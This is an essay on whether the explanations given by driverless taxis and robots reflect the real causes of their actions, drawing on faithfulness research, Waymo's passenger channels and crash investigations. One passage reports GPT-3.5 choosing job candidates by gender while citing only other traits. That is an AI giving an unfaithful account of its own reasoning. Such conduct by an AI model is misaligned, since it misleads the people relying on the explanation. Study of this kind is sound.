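# Do the explanations that autonomous vehicles and robots give their users reflect the real causes of their actions?

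## What it means for an explanation to match the cause of an action

Autonomous vehicles and robots choose their own movements from sensor data, and many also tell people why they moved as they did. These user-facing explanations may appear on a passenger's screen, come from a voice assistant or support staff, or be text generated by the same model that steers. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) argues for explanations in cars because they make people more willing to accept the vehicle, help people anticipate what it will do, and let person and vehicle communicate preferences to each other. A convincing story is enough to gain acceptance, but the other two purposes require an explanation related to how the vehicle actually decides.

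A hypothetical case shows how an explanation can misstate the cause of an action. A driverless taxi is travelling down a city street at 40 km/h when its radar picks up a reflection from a metal plate in the road. The software mistakes the reflection for a stationary object fifteen metres ahead, and the taxi brakes hard. A man is standing on the kerb, reading his phone. The cameras have detected him too, and the software has correctly predicted that he will stay where he is. The passenger's screen shows "Yielding to pedestrian", although the taxi braked because of the reflection.

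If a self-driving taxi brakes and tells its passenger that it is yielding to a pedestrian, but would have braked just as hard with nobody on the pavement, its explanation doesn't match the cause of the braking. The passenger is still satisfied with the explanation, because he can see the pedestrian and expects a careful car to yield.

### Cause as what makes a difference

Most of the research on this subject counts something as a cause of an action if the action would have been different without it, with everything else held fixed. This claim about what would have happened is called a counterfactual. Making the change and observing whether the action changes is called an intervention. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer designers of explainable systems, Miller (2017) traces the counterfactual idea back to David Hume and finds it in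 some form in most modern accounts of cause.

The definition matters because relying on correlation would give the wrong answer here. Over a year of city driving, hard braking and pedestrians near the kerb will occur together very often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a standard example of the same problem. A barometer reading and a storm are correlated because air pressure drives both, but an experimenter who moves the needle by hand will not bring on a storm. Likewise, removing the man from the kerb would not have stopped the taxi from braking.

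An intervention must be what the entry calls "surgical," meaning it can change the effect only by changing the suspected cause. Suppose an engineer replays the taxi's recording with the man edited out, but the edit leaves a smear of pixels in the lane. If the taxi brakes because of the smear, the replay is no evidence about whether the man caused the original braking.

Researchers have made this sort of edit to real driving images. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), a talk on work at the car-parts maker Valeo, describes a network that judged from an image whether a car could turn right. The network was flawed because obstacles on both sides of the road affected its decision, including traffic in the left lane. The researchers added or removed that traffic in the image and measured how much the network's output changed. They also tested whether people could find the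 flaw. None of the 20 people who saw the network's decisions without explanations found it. Of another 20 who saw images altered just enough to flip the decision, 65% found it, as did everyone who was given written explanations that the researchers had first checked by editing images.

The simple test fails when two causes would each have been sufficient. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of two fires approaching the same house. In the taxi's case, though, only the radar reflection was sufficient.

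### Two ways to get it wrong

An explanation can fail to match the cause of an action by citing a circumstance that made no difference or by omitting one that did. The explanation "Yielding to pedestrian" does both. Researchers can test whether a circumstance made a difference by intervening, which means changing it and checking whether the action changes.

Omission is the harder of the two to notice, since nothing in the text is false. In an example from outside driving, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked the language model GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a line or so of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills, or age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose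 the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, and the pattern is visible only when the results before and after the swap are compared.

Matton and colleagues estimate each factor's causal effect by changing its value in a question, keeping the other factors fixed, and computing how far the model's distribution of answers shifts (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the alternative values). They also count how often the model's explanations present the factor as having mattered. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the factors' causal effects and these frequencies, so a model scores high when it cites strong factors often and weak ones rarely. Because a correlation ignores overall level, a model that mentioned every factor a tenth as often would get the same score, so the measure detects misplaced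 emphasis better than a general tendency to leave factors out.

An explanation can give a false reason or omit a true one, and which does more harm depends on who uses it. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a loan applicant with a scientist. A false reason is harmful to the applicant, who will act on it. An omission is worse for the scientist, who can rule out false reasons but cannot recover a true one that is missing. A passenger is arguably more like the applicant, and a crash investigator more like the scientist.

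### Faithful, plausible, accurate, useful

The standard terms come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A car's or robot's explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the action inside the system that chose it. Some writers call this property "fidelity."

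Faithfulness and plausibility both differ from accuracy about the world. The message "Yielding to pedestrian" is plausible, and it describes the scene accurately because there is a pedestrian, but it is not faithful, because the taxi didn't brake for the pedestrian. "Braking for an object ahead" would be faithful, because the taxi braked for a reported object, but inaccurate, because there is no object in the street. It would probably also be less plausible, because the passenger would see an empty lane. A company that tuned its messages by asking riders which ones they found convincing would end up using the pedestrian message.

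Usefulness is separate from faithfulness. "Stopping briefly, please stay seated" gives no cause but may be just what a passenger needs. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Human judges cannot see the system's reasoning to compare the explanation with it, so their approval is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

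Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation that someone relies on, such as when a judge weighs a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The same worry applies to autonomous vehicles. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, an essay in favour of conversational explanations in these vehicles, imagines a passenger asking about an abrupt stop and seeing a recording of a child who had run towards the car after a ball. The recording would reassure almost anybody, but it would be just as reassuring if the car had stopped for another reason and the child had merely been in shot. This is why the essay also says that explanations must not "distort the true causality of the underlying systems".

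Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### Where the explanation gets its information

Kim and colleagues make a related distinction for driving. A rationalization justifies the vehicle's behaviour after the fact, while an introspective explanation draws on the system's internal state and represents the causal relation between its input and the vehicle's behaviour. They built text generators of both kinds. In one of their clips, the car slows down while the network controlling it is attending to the vehicle in front. The introspective versions accordingly mention a car ahead that is moving slowly or has stopped. The rationalizing version, which can attend to any part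 of the image, gives the reason that the car is "turning to the right".

Their distinction concerns where an explanation gets its information, whereas faithfulness concerns whether the explanation is right. Access to a machine's internal state makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one, as the taxi shows. Its screen software may well have found a pedestrian in the car's internal list of detected objects and printed the message. But the list held two objects, and the software picked the one that had no effect on the brakes.

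### Causes at several levels

The radar reflection is one link in the chain of causes behind the stop, and other links are equally true answers to the question "why did the taxi stop?" If the taxi then waits for half a minute because remote assistance (staff outside the vehicle who answer its questions or send it guidance) has told it to hold, the wait has a different cause from the stop.

| Level | Answer | How to check it |
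|---|---|---|
| Object detected | The software reported an object fifteen metres ahead | Delete the object and replay |
| Rule applied | The car brakes for any object blocking its lane | Replay without the rule |
| Software defect | The radar software lets reflections from metal plates through | Replay the raw radar data with a corrected filter |
| Remote command (for the wait) | A remote assistant told the car to hold | Replay without the command |

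*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) treats causal claims as true only relative to a model that fixes which factors are considered. Suppose a drunk 18-year-old dies in a single-car accident. Most people will blame the drinking, but a road engineer may point to the sharp bend, a politician to the legal drinking age, and a psychologist to a recent break-up. All of them can be right. However, a factor left out of the model can't be identified as a cause. For example, nobody can conclude that smoking caused a cancer from a model that doesn't include smoking. Similarly, if a self-driving taxi's screen software chooses from a fixed menu of messages and none of them mentions a sensor error, the passenger will never read about one.

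A question about cause must therefore specify its level before anyone can judge the answer. Otherwise a company could reply that its cars always stop for obstacles, which is true as a rule, without mentioning the defect. Miller adds that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. If they ask "Why did it stop rather than drive on?", the answer is the phantom object. If they ask "Why did it brake so hard rather than gently?", the answer is how late the object appeared. For a passenger's screen, the natural level is the object or instruction the car acted on, but an investigator will want to trace the causes further back.

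### Two designs, and where a cause could be read off

How easily anyone can find that object or instruction depends on the design of the driving software. The older design is a chain of separate modules, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the conventional approach. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, and a prediction module estimates where each will go. The planner then chooses the vehicle's trajectory, a series of future positions, and a controller turns that into steering and braking.

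The modules in such a taxi pass each other data with labels that people can understand, and engineers can record it. The log would show a pedestrian, predicted to stay put, and a stationary object in the lane. The log alone doesn't establish which of them made the taxi stop, but an engineer can delete each in turn, rerun the planner and see which deletion lets the taxi drive on. It may be much harder to find out why the perception module detected an object that wasn't there, particularly if that module is a neural network.

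The newer design replaces the chain with one network that developers train to turn camera images into movement, either by imitating human drivers or by trial and error. This removes the internal hand-overs and their labels. Kim and colleagues describe such networks as having no explainable states, only patterns of activation spread across the whole network. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), versions without language offer "no principled mechanism for inspecting their internal reasoning". An engineer can still intervene from outside by changing the image and watching the trajectory. The usual aid for looking inside is a map of the image regions that the network weights most heavily, but a highlighted region may not have affected the output, and Zablocki rates maps of this family as not faithful.

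A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds language to the single network, taking in camera images and text and producing both language and movements. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)). F is a large vision-language model that condenses the input x (images, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the vehicle's speed) into an internal representation, and H is an action head that converts this representation into a movement a. *ExploreVLA* (2026) contrasts these systems with earlier ones that narrated the drive without producing any control signals.

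Whether a VLA's text reveals the cause of an action depends on the model's architecture, though Hu and colleagues count interpretability among the design's advantages. In some VLAs, the action head works directly from the internal representation. The text and the trajectory then share a source, but neither has to influence the other. In others, such as AutoVLA, one model generates reasoning and trajectory in a single sequence, so the text can influence the movement if it comes first. In dual systems, the language model sends guidance to a separate planner, which can enforce its own safety constraints and might brake for a phantom obstacle regardless of the guidance.

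In a summary slide, Zablocki rates driving models that explain themselves in language as easy to understand but not faithful. The rating covers the whole class, and individual designs may do better. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that when a system is said to be interpretable by design, that claim must be verified with the same tests as any other. If the taxi ran on a vision-language-action model and had written "a pedestrian may step out, so I should brake", an engineer would still have to delete or reword that sentence and see whether the taxi braked anyway.

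## What passengers are told today, and which system tells them

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, communicates with passengers through pictures and short messages on a screen, automated voice messages, a conversational assistant, and human support staff. By January 2026 it was giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which sets out its passenger safety plan for the Californian regulator. These channels draw on different data and vary considerably in how closely they reflect what the planner was responding to. Other companies may connect their displays and assistants to the driving software differently, so Waymo's arrangements don't show how theirs work.

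### The scene on the screen

During a ride, Waymo's passenger screen shows a simplified live drawing of the street and the car's intended path. Ryan Powell, who then led Waymo's user-experience research and design, described the drawing in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a 2019 interview. Buildings are dim, other vehicles are flat blue rectangles, and the path is green. The screen shows pedestrians and cyclists in more detail, drawing them from the points that the car's lidar (a laser scanner) measures, so a passenger can see their arms and legs move.

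Powell's team chose this emphasis because, he said, riders care most about the other people on the road. An earlier version also drew nearby vehicles from laser points, but the laser reaches only the sides facing the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. The team worried that this would make riders doubt the technology and switched to rectangles. That was sensible, but it makes the picture an illustration based on the sensor data, with the gaps filled in.

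The picture shows detected objects and the planned path, but not which object affected the path. In the hypothetical case of the taxi that braked for a radar reflection while a man stood on the kerb, the picture would show the man in lifelike detail, but it would show the phantom object only if the designers had provided a way to draw it. A passenger who looked up would see the man and wrongly conclude, even without a message, that the car had stopped for him.

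### Status lines and spoken messages

Waymo adds short text messages to the picture, in what it calls a status layer. In a blog post on designing for trust, Waymo (2019) gave the example of a car that has stopped for a bit longer than usual. The screen shows "yielding to pedestrians", which according to Waymo "explicitly tells you what the car is doing and why it's stopped". Whether this is the real reason for the stop depends on how the software picks the message.

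Waymo applied for a patent on such messages in December 2019. *Application Monologue for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Pandit, Patel and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that condenses reports from several systems into a message for the rider. The perception system reports traffic lights and signs, the map provides permanent features such as school zones, and the route planner reports its decisions. A machine-learning model can report that the car is stuck in gridlock, and the remote assistance service may also supply information. This is a design, and the software in Waymo's cars may differ from it.

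The module often receives several of these reports at once, so it ranks them. It puts anything that makes the car stop first, such as a red light or a train on a crossing. It then ranks things likely to cause a long pause, such as a stop sign at a busy junction, followed by things that slow the car down, and finally things that make it depart from its normal course. The module may leave out the reason for a hesitation of one to ten seconds, because riders may hardly notice it, but it would explain a delay of 30 to 45 seconds.

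A message chosen this way can be faithful. When the perception system reports a red light and the car stops for it, the module can name the right cause. The system Pandit and colleagues describe would show that message by default, since it assigns high confidence both to the light being red and to the light delaying the car. But when two reports have the same rank, as the pedestrian and the phantom object might in the braking taxi, the module can reliably name the right one only if the planner reports which of them constrained the trajectory. The application gives yielding to a pedestrian as an example, but its sample messages include none for a sensor error.

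An illustration in the application shows a screen with the message "Waiting for intersection to clear" and a traffic-light icon to illustrate the reason. But the light may be green, with the car waiting for pedestrians or cyclists who are still in the intersection. In that case the text is correct, but a passenger who takes the reason from the icon will get it wrong.

Another sample message, "Figuring this out", is for moments when the software needs time to choose its next action. It doesn't mention anything in the street, and passengers may not find it reassuring. But it is arguably the most faithful message on the list, because the delay in choosing is the reason the car isn't moving.

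Pandit and colleagues would have the car speak the same messages aloud, including when a passenger asks what it is doing. The speech would come from the same module as the text and use the same information. In Waymo's current service, passengers can turn on assistive audio, which Waymo describes as giving more information during the ride, "e.g. why the car is yielding", and as particularly helpful to people with vision disabilities. The filing doesn't explain how the software arrives at these reasons. Powell said in 2019 that Waymo used sound sparingly for passengers in general. One of the few uses he gave was to explain a sudden brake for something the passenger can't see, which is also when a passenger is least able to check the explanation.

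### An assistant that cannot see the driving

Passengers in the Ojai, Waymo's new purpose-built taxi, can also talk to Gemini, Google's language model. *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reported in August that the assistant had become available to all Ojai riders after a period of early access. Riders can ask it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop, or give the destination and arrival time. It also seems natural to ask it why the car has just braked.

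But the assistant has almost no information to base an explanation on. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, Gemini operates independently of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system, and "does not have access to real-time driving data". It can pass on a spoken request to pull over but has no other control over the car's movement or route. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the separation in the same terms. If a passenger asked about a hard brake, the model would have only the question, some facts about the trip, and general knowledge of how driverless cars behave. It could give a believable answer about a pedestrian or a cyclist without any information about why the car braked.

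Waymo's instructions for a version of its AI assistant that it had not yet released forbade the assistant to explain the car's actions. Jane Manchun Wong found them by reverse-engineering Waymo's app and published them in December 2025 in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. A system prompt is text that a developer gives a language model to govern its conversations, and this one had more than 1,200 lines. If a rider questioned or complained about what the car was doing, the assistant was to "NEVER speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" the driving system's actions. It was to decline politely, make a general statement about safety, and direct any complaint to the app's feedback page. One approved reply reads, in full, "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." If a rider asked the same out-of-scope question a third time,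 the assistant was to offer to talk about something else or direct the rider to the Support button.

The rest of the prompt fits an assistant that has no connection to the driving system. It lists twelve functions the model could call, covering the cabin lights, music, fan and temperature, calls to support, and the car's location. None of them returns the detected objects or the planner's decisions. The prompt also tells the model to refer to the driving system in the third person. For the question "How do you see the road?", it marks as correct an answer saying that the Waymo Driver uses lidar, cameras and radar, and marks as wrong an answer beginning with "I". It refers riders to a screen called "CarView" for a view of what the car perceives, so the scene picture was still part of the service six years after Powell described it.

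It is not publicly known whether the released assistant keeps the rule. The two companies' announcements don't mention it, and other things have changed since the prompt that Wong found. For example, that version could not take a request to pull over and sent riders to a button instead. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that features under development might or might not reach riders. The assistant's lack of access to the data, which Waymo has confirmed, matters more than the rule. If the rule has gone, any reason the assistant gives for a particular manoeuvre is a guess, because it lacks that access.

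That is a good argument for keeping the refusal. A refusal can't give a passenger a false reason, which she couldn't tell from a real one and might act on later. If she believes the taxi braked for the man on the kerb, she may expect the next one to brake for anyone standing there, and step out in front of it too confidently.

The rule bars the assistant from offering or confirming a reason for the car's actions, so the rider learns nothing even when the cause is obvious and harmless. A passenger in the back seat who can't see the junction and asks whether the car is waiting at a red light would get a sentence about safety. The rule also covers news reports, videos and past accidents. A lack of live data hardly explains that, so this part looks more like a communications policy, which fits the prompt's instruction that the assistant is not a spokesperson for the driving system's performance.

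Waymo's assistant could explain the car's actions without inventing reasons, by using information from the driving software. The patent application already describes a module that receives reports from that software and composes spoken messages that a passenger can ask for. An assistant that only read out the current status line would add no errors, although it would repeat any in the line. The separation between Gemini and the driving system would have to let messages through to Gemini, but a short message about a red light wouldn't give the assistant any control over the car.

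Wong's prompt had separate instructions for nervous and critical passengers, and it let the assistant say more to the nervous ones. If a rider said "That seems close", the assistant was to acknowledge the feeling and reply that the car "is designed to maintain a safe distance from everything it sees". An assistant without driving data cannot know whether the distance is safe at that moment. The reply gives no cause, so it isn't an unfaithful explanation, but it would be the same whether the rider was unused to being driven by a computer or had noticed a real fault.

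### Language inside the driving system

Gemini also has a role in Waymo's driving software, so passengers could easily mistake the voice in the cabin for the system that drives the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post from December 2025, describes the Waymo Foundation Model, a large model from which the company derives the software in its cars. One component, designed for quick reactions, combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces objects, their meaning, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that later parts of the network can use but people can't read. A slower component, the "Driving VLM", is a vision-language model for making sense of rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then tuned it on its own driving data.

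Both components feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so an object detector alone might find nothing blocking the car's way. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

Waymo describes what the vision-language model sends to the decoder as a "semantic signal". The post doesn't describe this signal as sentences, and it mentions no output to passengers. The assistant in the cabin runs independently, so there is no known way for language from the driving model to reach a passenger. If the car turned round because of the fire, the passenger would have to learn the reason from a status line, from a support agent, or by looking out of the window.

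The same design may limit what a status line can report. Waymo's model produces structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, alongside the embeddings. The company uses these outputs to check that the driving is correct and safe, and a message module could read them too. But the decoder also uses the embeddings, so a trajectory may depend on something that isn't in the list of objects, and a message based on that list would omit it.

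The cars also have a separate validation layer that checks each trajectory the model generates. If the layer rejects a trajectory, the car's next movement is partly due to that rejection. The message "Slowing down for cyclist" might then correctly describe what the model proposed but omit why the car did something else.

### What a support agent can find out

A passenger who gets no answer from the screen or the assistant can press a button and speak to a person. Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, and the Rider Support agent has "live information about the state of the trip". The filing doesn't specify whether this includes information about the planner. If the agent can see only that the car is stationary and four minutes from its destination, the agent knows less about the stop than the passenger does.

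When a trip is interrupted, Remote Assistance or the Event Response team, which manages collisions and other disruptions, may become involved. Either may use the car's camera feeds "and/or other signals" to "determine possible reasons for the interruption". If they have only the cameras, they can identify only possible reasons. Staff watching video of the taxi that braked for a reflection would see an empty lane and a man with a phone, and would probably reach the same wrong conclusion as the passenger. To find the real cause, they would need at least the list of objects the car detected.

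Staff can explain a car's movement much better when they caused it themselves. A car may proceed on information from Remote Assistance, and in very limited circumstances Event Response agents can move a car remotely, for example from a motorway lane onto the hard shoulder at very low speed. Someone at Waymo then knows first-hand what they were asked and how they answered, or why they moved the car. Rider Support is a separate team, though, so that person's explanation still has to reach the agent speaking to the passenger. Event Response agents train in both remote assistance and rider support, which should make this easier in the more serious cases.

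Waymo's public help page on interrupted rides gives only general reasons for a stop. Waymo tells passengers that sometimes "the car just needs a moment to decide how to proceed", and lists mechanical trouble, flat tyres and collisions as other causes. Support will call, "share more details", and tell the passenger whether the car can continue on its own. An agent can accurately describe what happens next without knowing why the car stopped.

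The wording of a message also doesn't show whether an employee chose it. Waymo's staff can play recordings to people nearby through the car's external speakers, including "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way". An employee may have picked that sentence after looking at the camera feed, even though the "I" suggests that the car is reporting its own condition. The car can also play some recordings without staff, and a bystander would hear no difference.

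California's rules focus more on whether passengers can get an answer than on where the answer comes from. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's safety plan on 14 August 2026, lists what such a plan must cover. A company must educate passengers about the technology, let them contact it during the ride, and ensure that they receive "a timely and complete response". Before approving the plan, the commission's staff also asked for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and its communications with riders. The list does not explicitly require a stated reason to match the cause of the car's behaviour. A company could meet the response requirement with a prompt but mistaken account of why the car stopped, unless the regulator took "complete"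 to include "correct".

| Waymo channel | Source of the words or picture | Access to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scene picture | Detected objects and the planned path, drawn to suit riders | Shows the path but not which object shaped it |
| Status lines | In the patent design, a module that ranks reports from perception, maps, the route planner and remote assistance | Partial; depends on whether the planner reports what constrained it |
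| Assistive audio | Automated messages; in the patent design, the same module as the status lines | Not described for the current service |
| Gemini assistant | A language model with trip information and cabin controls | None |
| Rider Support | An agent with live information about the trip | Not described; may depend on other teams |
| Remote Assistance and Event Response | Staff using camera feeds and other signals | Direct knowledge of their own instructions; otherwise they may have to infer the cause |

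## What incident investigations show about stated and actual causes

After a crash or a mass breakdown, investigators can sometimes obtain logs that passengers and support agents never see. Their findings are the best public check on the reasons people heard at the time. The best-investigated cases include Uber's fatal crash of 2018 and Cruise's crash of 2023, which engineers and federal investigators examined in detail, but neither car was carrying a passenger. In Wuhan in March 2026, stranded passengers received several explanations, but five months later there was still no official finding to compare them with. For Waymo's incidents, there is limited evidence of both what passengers were told and what investigators found.

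### Wuhan: several reasons and no finding

At least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

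One passenger told Chinese reporters that the car had turned a corner and then stopped. The screen showed "Driving system malfunction", in AP's (2026) translation, and said staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, and the agent who answered blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on the ring road. About half an hour into his wait, an automated voice blamed a "network issue" while the app still showed the trip as active, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). The police announced a "system failure" the next day and were still investigating, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

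These statements could all be true of the same event, because they describe it at different levels and "system failure" covers almost anything. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor quoted by Wang, thought a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars stopped together. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, goes further, stating without citing an official source that the cars lost their link to the cloud and that this triggered a programmed safety stop.

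If that is right, the voice message and the agent named the trigger, and the on-screen message incorrectly blamed the driving system, which had worked as intended. But none of the messages would have told a passenger why the car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road instead of at the roadside.

The passengers' experiences don't settle the matter. The first passenger's SOS call went through in about a dozen seconds, so the car could still reach the company, though perhaps by a separate phone connection. Another passenger said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

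City officials promised on 2 April to publish what they found. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that China had suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles because of the outage. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, but in September FintecDaily noted that the company had still not disclosed what triggered the failure. The company's screen and staff had given the same passenger different reasons ten minutes apart, and it is still unclear which reason was right.

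### Tempe: what the software did in 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. It had no passengers and did not explain its behaviour to anyone, so the case shows only how hard it can be to see the cause of a car's actions.

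The city's police chief gave an early public explanation. She had watched the car's video, and the next day she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been hard to avoid in any driving mode, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its final report in late 2019. It found that the car's sensors, which included radar and lidar that work without light, unlike a camera, had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

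The software detected Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Instead, it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking in case of a false alarm, so the car began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

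According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and Uber's poor safety management was one contributing factor. This finding covers the whole event, including what people should have done, so it differs from the explanation of why the software braked late, though both are correct.

If a passenger had been in the back and the screen had drawn its messages from the planner, it might have shown "Slowing for cyclist" in the last fifth of a second before the crash. That message would have been faithful in the narrow sense that the car was slowing because of an object labelled as a bicycle. But it would not have explained why the car slowed so late, which was what mattered about the crash.

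Investigators could reconstruct the sequence because Uber's system stored labelled objects and predicted paths in separate modules, but their account changed as they worked. In their preliminary report, two months after the crash, they relayed Uber's explanation that emergency braking was switched off while the car was under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. The discarded tracking history and the one-second delay came out only later, which shows that a company's first technical explanation may be true but far from complete.

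### San Francisco: a true statement that stopped too early

Cruise, the driverless-car company that General Motors then controlled, gave an accurate but incomplete public account of its crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. It correctly said that a human hit-and-run driver had propelled a woman into the path of an empty Cruise car, which had "braked aggressively to minimize impact". It left out that the car, after stopping, started again and dragged the woman about 6 metres as it tried to pull over.

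General Motors and Cruise had the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports, which Cruise released in January 2024, found that the car moved the second time because its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was designed to pull the car out of traffic after a side impact, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. The woman's legs were in view of one of the side cameras throughout, but the software did not identify or track her as a person under the car.

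There was again no passenger. A passenger shown a message such as "Pulling over after a collision" would have learned the planner's reason but not the error behind it.

The greater failure was in what Cruise told regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day but did not mention it. They intended the video to show it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

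Cruise did not have to invent a cause to leave out part of the explanation. Its statement described the first half of the event correctly and omitted the second, and readers had no way to notice the gap. Regulators could find it because they could insist on seeing the full video, which a passenger who gets a misleading sentence on a screen can't do.

### Waymo: the second reason is often the better one

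Waymo's cases are less severe, and several include a statement from the company to a rider or the public. In the earliest, which the AI Incident Database dates to 6 May 2021, a driverless Waymo taxi in Chandler, Arizona, stopped at a lane blocked by cones, obstructed traffic, and drove away from the support crew when they reached it. Waymo told the passenger, Joel Johnson, at the time that the cones had confused the car. It also told him that a remote specialist had given the car "incorrect guidance", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*.

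The cones explain why the car got stuck, and the guidance helps explain why it kept having trouble. Johnson could see the cones from the back seat but could not have known about the guidance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes this kind of exchange, in which a car facing an unusual row of cones sends an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can see the camera feeds and a picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. Waymo was therefore in a good position to explain the mistake, which it did in this case.

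Waymo's filing to the Californian regulator about the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 suggests that its cars stood at junctions because of both dark traffic lights and slow answers from remote staff. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had been doing so without notable trouble since noon. Some also ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. At about 5 p.m. those requests began to far exceed their usual volume, the answers slowed down, and some cars waited until they got one. On this account, a passer-by who blamed the dark lights would have been only partly right, because an unlit signal alone would not have held a car for long.

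Waymo's fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. that day. The company warned against blaming all of them on the signals, since congestion or other drivers caused some. It added that nobody can determine with certainty, in every case, whether a stopped car needed the help it received "without expert manual review of each individual stoppage event". If Waymo, which holds the logs, needs an expert to establish what a car was waiting for, a support agent is unlikely to be able to do so while on the phone with a rider.

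### School buses and a repair that doubled as a test

Waymo's school bus incidents are the best-documented case in which a deeper cause emerged after the first explanation. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo said publicly that the car had approached from an angle at which the bus's flashing lights and stop sign "were not visible" (The Washington Times, 2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) adds that the car first stopped and then drove round the front of the bus.

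In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and gave a quite different reason for such behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote and the regulator, NHTSA, published. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, the system sometimes determined that a car correctly waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

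A faithful message to a passenger would have been something like "Moving to avoid blocking the bus". It would have alarmed anyone who could see the stop arm, and Waymo's support staff would have learned from it exactly what was wrong.

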